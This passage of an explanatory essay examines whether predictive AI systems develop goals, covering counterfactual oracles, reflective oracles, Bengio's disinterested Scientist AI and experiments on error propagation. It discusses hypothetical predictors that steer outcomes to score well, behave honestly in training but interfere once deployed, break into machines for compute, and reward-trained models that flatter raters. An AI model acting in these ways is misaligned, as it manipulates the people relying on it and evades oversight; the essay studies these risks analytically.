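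In the design Rubi and Johannes describe, a random device hides a small share of the forecasts until the outcomes are known. Only the hidden forecasts count when engineers update the system. Suppose the festival has a 0.3 chance if nobody hears a forecast and the usual 0.1 + 0.8q if people hear one. A score maximiser now does best by forecasting 0.3, because its forecast has no effect in the cases that count. If people hear 0.3, the true chance becomes 0.34, so the forecast is wrong. Users may want this, since a forecast that a fire will kill a hundred people is most useful if everyone leaves and it turns out to be wrong.

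One of the design's weaknesses is that the operators will still want to know a hidden answer, so they may ask again in different words. If the device hides each answer with a 1% chance, they will hear the second one 99% of the time. The first forecast stays hidden and still counts, but the outcome now depends on a closely related answer that people have heard. The system may then learn to favour fixed points after all.

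Two counterfactual oracles can also undo each other's protection. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will see its own forecast but people will see the other's. If people respond as they do in the festival example, a forecast of 0.9 from one oracle should lead the other to forecast 0.82, and the first should then forecast 0.756. They agree only at 0.5, the fixed point that hiding the forecasts was supposed to avoid.

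Asking instead about a world with no oracle may not help, because people in that world might build one to answer the same question. A world in which nobody can build oracles may be too different from ours to be informative. Readers of the 2012 argument foresaw that if governments and businesses came to depend on forecasts, every answer about a world without forecasts might be that the economy crashes. It is also unclear how to train a predictor to answer such questions, since nobody can observe the outcomes in a world where oracles are impossible.

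A more modest proposal is to have the oracle forecast what would happen if a simple machine with fixed answers replaced it. If the machine always announces 0.3, the oracle forecasts 0.34 and doesn't adjust for the effect of announcing 0.34. This gives a single answer about a world close to ours. The quality of that answer depends on the simple machine, so the oracle must not choose the machine.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its forecast and the world. They consider this the ideal for safety, but they don't expect it to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely. Training on old records doesn't determine whether an oracle is consequence-blind, because its forecasts never affected those records. Hiding forecasts helps only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind, and the examples with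 repeated questions and multiple oracles show that it may not.

### Does the argument apply to M?

Muehlhauser's argument assumes that one of the predictor's hypotheses contains the predictor, which is false for M. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows exactly how hard M is to compute, and M's forecasts are harder to compute than M itself.

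We can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight when it finishes printing x, so the estimate never falls. A forecast is the ratio M(xb)/M(x), which can rise or fall as the two estimates grow. In the toy machine, a slow program for 0011... lowered the forecast from 1 to 2/3. Leike and Hutter prove that no procedure can approach M's forecasts only from below, so a computer can only keep revising its guesses until they settle.

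A program in M's mixture can't revise its output in this way, because it can't change a bit after printing it. A program that simulated a town reacting to M's exact forecasts would sometimes have to print the town's reaction before it could determine which forecast the town had heard. So the mixture can contain programs that simulate approximations of M, but not M itself.

This matters most if a listener carries out Putnam's construction against M by always producing the bit M gave the lower probability. Leike and Hutter show that M then gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(-t). If a 500-bit program could print this sequence, M would have to give every initial part of it a probability of at least 2^(-500), but the first 501 bits have a probability of at most 2^(-501). The same argument rules out programs of any other length, so no program can print the sequence. M never learns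 the pattern and loses at least one bit on every step.

Other listeners cause no such failure. Suppose a listener copies whichever bit the toy predictor considers more likely. After "00", the probability of another 0 is 2/3, so the listener produces a 0, and the data are 0000.... On the other toy machine, where the 2-bit program prints 0011... and the 3-bit program prints 0000..., the probability of another 0 is 1/3, so the listener produces a 1, and the data are 0011.... A program can print either sequence, so M's guarantee would hold for both.

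The forecast determines the future here, but the predictor doesn't steer in the sense used for agents. The outcome depends on the lengths of two programs, and no step compares what the two futures would be like. If 0011... stood for a disaster, the calculation would be the same. This answers the claim that M wants its forecasts to come true, but the forecast could still cause harm.

A real predictor is computable, so Leike and Hutter's result doesn't stop it from modelling itself. The forum contributor whose claim prompted the 2011 argument had thought M was safe because it couldn't include itself. When he accepted the argument, he conceded that a computable approximation might behave differently.

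### Predictors that contain themselves

M cannot model other predictors as powerful as itself. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) regard this as a serious flaw, since the real world can contain such predictors. Their solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Given a program and a number p, the oracle returns whether the program prints a 1 with probability above p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

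Allowing the device to answer at random prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the device about whether the program will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the device always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so the device would be wrong either way. But if the device answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the device is allowed to answer at random.

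A version of the Solomonoff predictor that uses this device can consider hypotheses that include the predictor itself. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that its forecasts converge on the truth in any world that a program with access to the device could generate. Against a listener who always produces the less likely bit, it ends up giving each bit a probability of 0.5. The listener then has no less likely bit to choose, and the forecast is correct.

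Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world. The theory also permits more than one, with different consequences. In the example with the sponsors, one consistent oracle always returns the answer that the festival's chance is above 0.3, and another never does. The predictor takes its answers from whichever oracle it has, so we can't attribute the festival's outcome to the predictor's preferences.

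*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a broader theory. Its hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, rather than an environment outside it as in AIXI, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. Because the hypotheses include the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth, the predictions converge. Two such agents can predict each other without contradiction, even though each is predicting the other's predictions.

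An agent of this kind also learns about the world from its own behaviour. Universes with similar agents take fewer bits to describe than universes with dissimilar ones, so the preference for short programs favours the hypothesis that others will act as it does. Suppose it plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because it scores higher whatever the copy does. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates to get 3 rather than 1.

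That comparison happens in a separate step, such as planning, which Meulemans and colleagues add to turn predictions into decisions. This step also needs a reward. Without it, the system would still predict its own next move, but it wouldn't choose the move for its reward of 3.

If the system maximises a score, however, self-prediction can extend its influence. Suppose two copies of a score maximiser each forecast the festival in their own town, but the volunteers in each town read only the other town's forecast. A copy that considers only the effects it causes has no reason to exaggerate, because its own volunteers don't see its announcement. If both copies reason this way, both announce 0.5. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will announce should pick 0.96, because it can expect the other to do the same, and two announcements of 0.96 would make both festivals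 more predictable. Hiding each forecast from the people it concerns would stop the first kind of score maximiser from steering, but not the second.

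## Does training a predictor produce goals?

Training a neural network is a search for a good score, and the formula for M contains no such search. Engineers start with a network with random parameters. An algorithm called gradient descent measures the network's log loss on some data, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the engineers have one network that fits the data well, whereas M keeps every program that fits.

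A single network can still behave like a mixture. The largest networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained matched an exact Bayesian average over many sources. But a good fit is only evidence about how a network behaves on data like its training data. M's forecast for a new situation follows from the lengths of the programs, whereas two networks with the same training loss can behave differently in a situation that neither was trained on.

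Suppose engineers train two networks, a fixed-point finder and a score maximiser, on records of past festivals for which nobody published a forecast. With no forecast to affect the festivals, both networks do best by reporting the plain probability, and they have the same loss. But in the town whose volunteers react to the forecast, the fixed-point finder announces 0.5 and the score maximiser announces 0.96. The engineers could not have used the records to tell the networks apart, so the forecast the town gets depends on which kind of network gradient descent tends to find.

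### From accuracy to wants

A contributor to an online forum argued that training would tend to find predictors that pursue accuracy by any available means. In the contributor's example, the most accurate possible system for predicting a camera's images would take control of the camera and feed it a blank image forever. One reply is that engineers train a network on a fixed set of recordings rather than searching for the most accurate possible system. They don't act on the network's outputs until training is over, so taking control of a camera never improves its score.

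The contributor answered that, to predict well on many subjects, a network has to make thousands of small internal choices every second, of the kind Gwern counts as actions. Training shapes all of these choices to improve accuracy. If the network later became able to get more computing power by breaking into other machines, using that ability to predict more accurately would be a natural extension of what it already did. The contributor accepted that this doesn't necessarily follow and called it a default assumption.

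However, at least two descriptions fit the network's behaviour in training. It may do whatever raises accuracy, or it may carry out many operations that happen to raise accuracy. Only the first suggests that it would break into other machines. A compressor with the built-in rule "test A, then B if A fails" also makes choices that serve compression, but it wouldn't rent more computers if it could.

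The contributor thought the first description more likely for very hard tasks, because a system that works out how to reach a goal can handle cases that a collection of rules can't. This is plausible for tasks such as running a company. It is less clear for prediction, where the network's only output is a probability. The planning that researchers have found inside language models concerned words slightly later in the same text, which is very different from planning to acquire computers.

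### Two ways to score a predictor

One reader replied that the argument depends on a loss function that nobody uses. A predictor's loss depends on the data, and once people act on its forecasts, the data depend on the predictor. This gives two different quantities that training might reduce:

- the predictor's loss in the world that its own use produces
- that loss minus the lowest loss any predictor could have had on the same data

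The festival shows the difference. The losses here use natural logarithms, as before:

| Announcement | True chance then | Predictor's loss | Lowest possible loss on the same data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.460 | 0.390 | 0.070 |

An algorithm that took the predictor's effects on the town into account when reducing its loss would favour 0.96 and so produce a score maximiser. The reader agreed that this would be dangerous. But the algorithm would have to compute how each change to the network would change the volunteers' behaviour. Ordinary training treats the data as given and only improves the fit to them. It therefore moves the announcement from 0.96 towards 0.5, where the difference is zero, just as repeatedly retraining the festival forecaster does.

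The contributor objected that a difference of zero needn't be safe. A predictor that seized control of its data source and filled it with coin tosses would also reach zero, because no predictor can do better than chance on coin tosses. The reader replied that training would not produce such a predictor. Suppose a predictor has made its data almost random, but 1s still come up 51% of the time. Gradient descent would reinforce learning to give 1s a probability of 51%, because that improves the fit to the data already collected. It would not reinforce making future data more random, which doesn't improve that fit.

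This reply seems right about what training rewards. It applies even more strongly to the case the contributor had in mind, where the engineers collected all the data before the network made any forecasts.

### Good behaviour only in training

The contributor then argued that a capable network could work out how to change the world without being rewarded for it or practicing it. During training it would forecast honestly, since that gives the lowest loss, and it would start to interfere only once people were using it. Its training loss would be the same as a harmless network's, so training couldn't remove the tendency to interfere.

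The reader answered that the same reasoning applies to absurd cases. A network that forecasts well in training and afterwards only displays a picture of a paperclip would also have a perfect training loss, but we don't expect training to produce one. So we need a specific reason to expect the interfering network.

The reader's better point was that gradient descent builds networks gradually. Before a network could reliably distinguish training from use, it would sometimes mistake training for use and distort a forecast. For example, suppose an event in the training data has a probability of 0.5, and the network makes this mistake 1% of the time and gives 0.96 instead. Each distorted forecast adds 0.94 to the expected loss, which averages to about 0.009 over all its forecasts. Gradient descent can remove this extra loss by weakening the part that distorts forecasts or by improving the part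 that recognises training. The reader thought weakening the distorting part would be much easier.

The comparison with the paperclip isn't entirely fair, because pursuing accuracy after training, unlike displaying a paperclip, has something in common with forecasting accurately during training. The argument from gradual change is stronger, but it depends on a tendency to interfere appearing before the ability to recognise training. A network might learn to recognise training for other reasons, since knowing where a text comes from helps to predict it. If so, it might never go through a stage when interfering hurts its performance in training. The contributor admitted not knowing which kind of network gradient descent would favour, and neither side offered an experiment.

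### A predictor with no stake in events

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a training method that deliberately gives the predictor no reward for changing the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing the design under the name Scientist AI.

The predictor gives probabilities to statements such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Its target is the Bayesian forecast given a fixed set of data and a prior that favours short descriptions. The ideal version therefore closely resembles the Solomonoff predictor, except that its hypotheses are programs describing causes and effects in the world.

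The predictor's answers must depend only on the question, the data, the starting probabilities and its computing limits. It can forecast the effects of its own announcements like anything else, but no part of training may reward, penalise or select a version because of those effects. This rules out training several versions, releasing them all and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors, because that would favour versions that made the world easier to predict. Engineers may add what happened after a release to the data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary records.

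The design is also meant to keep goals from entering through the data. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so a network that imitates the text may also imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Bengio and colleagues would label every record as either an established fact or something that somebody said. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim was true.

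Bengio and colleagues define having no stake in the future as a kind of symmetry. If we can relabel future events without changing the past or any of the starting probabilities, the predictor's answers must not change either. In their example, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, if that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any announcement in that range is correct, so a perfectly accurate predictor could still steer the counter to 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

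The symmetry rule forbids steering towards 10. Nothing in the starting probabilities distinguishes left from right, so the forecast for a step right from -5 must equal the forecast for a step left from 5. A predictor steering towards 10 would assign 3/4 to the first step but only 1/4 to the second. However, the rule allows steering towards 0, because that pushes right from -5 and left from 5 equally. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also require the symmetry only of the training process, because a network with random parameters would almost certainly violate it.

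### What the safety theorem proves

The main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a safety check in place, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. The theorem states:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when randomly initialised networks are grouped by loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

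The proof takes a few lines, because it assumes that C has a limit and the rest follows from the definitions. The theorem's practical value depends on how large C and R are, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can calculate either directly. They argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous networks, and that R should be small because serious harm would take many errors that all support the same plan.

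Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, with 100 critical replies each, the predictor would have to pass 10,000 harmful replies as safe. If 1% of networks made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^(-20,000). They call this figure illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

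This caveat matters because many errors in a neural network can have the same cause. A network that underestimates one kind of slow psychological harm might therefore pass all 10,000 replies. If 1% of networks with a similar loss had this flaw, R would be at least 0.01. Bengio and colleagues recognise that errors could share a cause, but give only informal reasons for thinking this is rare. They suggest searching for dangerous networks among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

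LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the work, describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which doesn't compare this predictor's accuracy with that of predictors trained in other ways.

The predictor isn't supposed to choose actions, so the design puts that job in separate program code, called a scaffold. The scaffold can search databases, run tools and decide which answers to release. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk. It also chooses between forecasts when several would be correct. In the town whose sponsors pay only if the forecast is above 0.3, announcing 0 and announcing 0.9 are both correct, and the scaffold would choose by a rule that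 people had written and could inspect. This seems better than leaving the choice to whatever a network happened to learn, although someone still has to write a good rule. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't.

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and leave a lot for later work. They set requirements for labelling the data but don't provide a method. Their argument doesn't cover people who misuse honest forecasts, groups of interacting predictors, or the safety of agents built on the predictor. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or starting probabilities to make the correct Bayesian forecast harmful. The design only partly addresses the possibility that a network contains information it can't express in words.

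### Objections to the design

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a reply to an earlier version of the proposal, objects that such a system's answers could be dangerous even if it had no goals. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do the research. The objection is fair for any system that writes plans. The newer design outputs probabilities for statements, so someone else has to propose the plan, and the safety check can withhold the answer. A user could still test thousands of plans and carry out the one with the highest probability of success.

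The same critic argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, because a correlation between two things doesn't show which causes the other, or whether something else causes both. A commenter replied that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that a system relying on this would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

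Both positions seem overstated. A predictor can learn a drug's effect from a randomised trial in its data without having run the trial. But it can't learn the result of a trial that nobody has run, and a system that chooses its own experiments should learn faster. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold gather information. This brings back some of the agency the predictor lacks, but puts it in code that people can read.

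The critic's other main worry is that training on human text brings back a predictor that can play malicious characters. The labels are meant to prevent this, but nobody knows yet whether a network trained on labelled claims would still distinguish "X is true" from "someone said X" in subjects where it had seen few established facts. Other readers object more broadly, as the forum contributor did, that selecting networks for accuracy could produce a hidden agent whatever the designers intend. The theorem counters this objection only if C and R are small.

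### Tests that might separate predictors from agents

Arguments about what gradient descent will find would matter less if we could test the finished network. One proposal is to show a model a transcript in which it has repeatedly made mistakes and see what it does next. An agent that wants to succeed has no reason to keep making mistakes, whereas a predictor should treat them as evidence about who is writing and forecast more.

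Suppose 90% of writers make a mistake in 1% of their steps, and the other 10% make one in 30% of their steps. Before reading anything, a Bayesian predictor gives a mistake a probability of 3.9%. After one mistake this rises to 23%, and after two in a row to 30%. If a system wrote each step by sampling from these forecasts, each mistake it made would raise its chance of making another.

The test follows from viewing language models as text predictors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers how to use such predictors safely by choosing inputs that lead them to predict desirable outputs, but warns that this could still have fatal problems.

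Several experiments have found that mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models were less accurate on turn 100 of a long task when more errors had been planted in the record of their earlier turns. This went beyond the usual decline on long inputs, and larger models were no less susceptible. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. When the input contained failed attempts, performance fell by 10–20%, and the new errors had a similar structure to the old ones. Even feedback on the failed attempts did not remove the effect.

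*Pigeonholing* (2026) examines whether confidence protects a model from earlier mistakes in its input. It measures the correlation, across problems, between a model's accuracy with and without those mistakes. After two mistakes, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's normal accuracy on a problem was therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy after mistakes.

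Other results look less like pure prediction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model tested corrected some of the errors researchers planted in its reasoning. Success rates still fell by an average of 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, was an exception and recovered much better.

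*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a correct solution and made the model continue from there. By the paper's more careful count, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error 45% of the time, corrected the error 27% of the time, and reached a wrong answer because of it 28% of the time. A cruder count based on fixed rules put the last figure at 43%.

These percentages don't measure agency. A person who wants the right answer can still be misled by an error in their notes, and a pure predictor should sometimes correct errors because people sometimes correct themselves when they write out their reasoning. To measure agency, researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour with an accurate forecast of the text, as with the rhymes. Most of the models in these experiments had also been trained further after learning to predict text, so the results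 are weak evidence about prediction alone.

A related proposal is to show a system examples of deliberately limited effort. The examples might speed up a program through small local edits, although a complete redesign would make it faster. A predictor should continue with small edits, whereas a system that wanted speed should redesign the program if it could do so without being penalized. This test is closer to the definition of wanting, because the two systems would select different results, but the proposal did not include an experiment.

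### Turning predictors into agents

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to correct themselves by imitation. They put artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained the models to produce the corrections. This barely helped, and models that noticed their own errors often repeated them. One reason was that the artificial errors differed from those the models made themselves. Wu and colleagues think this helps explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and receives rewards for good ones.

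Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of building an AI assistant. According to LawZero, a system usually first learns to imitate a vast amount of human text, then receives rewards for answers that users approve of. In a common version, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). A smaller β lets training move the model further from its original forecasts.

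For example, suppose a text predictor would reply to a poem with plain criticism 90% of the time and flattery 10% of the time. Raters give one kind of reply a reward of 3 and the other a reward of 1:

| | Chance of flattery |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% |
| Raters prefer flattery, β = 1 | 45% |
| Raters prefer flattery, β = 0.5 | 86% |
| Raters prefer criticism, β = 0.5 | 0.2% |

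Training on fixed text would leave the chance at 10% in every row, because the raters' preferences aren't in the text. Reinforcement learning selects answers for their effect on the raters, so changing the rewards the raters give changes the result, just as changing the payoffs changed the bettor's bet.

After training on rewards, the model may still work much like a predictor. Bayes' rule also multiplies old probabilities by a factor for each answer, so we could describe the new model as predicting the text of a writer whom raters like. This description is reasonable when the rewards are for single replies, but it fits less well when the reward comes only at the end of a long task, such as repairing a large program, because training then favours any series of actions that leads to success, and planning is a good way to find one.

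Software can also turn a predictor into an agent without further training. A short program can use the predictor to estimate the probability that each of three plans will work, then carry out the most promising one. As with the bettor, the goal comes from outside the predictor. Many AI agents use a looser arrangement in which the program runs whatever commands the model writes, feeds the results back to the model and prompts it to continue.

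The goals of today's agents are therefore weak evidence that prediction by itself produces goals, because rewards and surrounding software are enough to explain them. They are better evidence that people rarely leave a predictor on its own for long, since adding rewards and software makes it more useful. Bengio and colleagues exclude any predictor that learns from the consequences of its own actions, so their theorem would not cover a model trained with rewards, even if all the theorem's assumptions were true.
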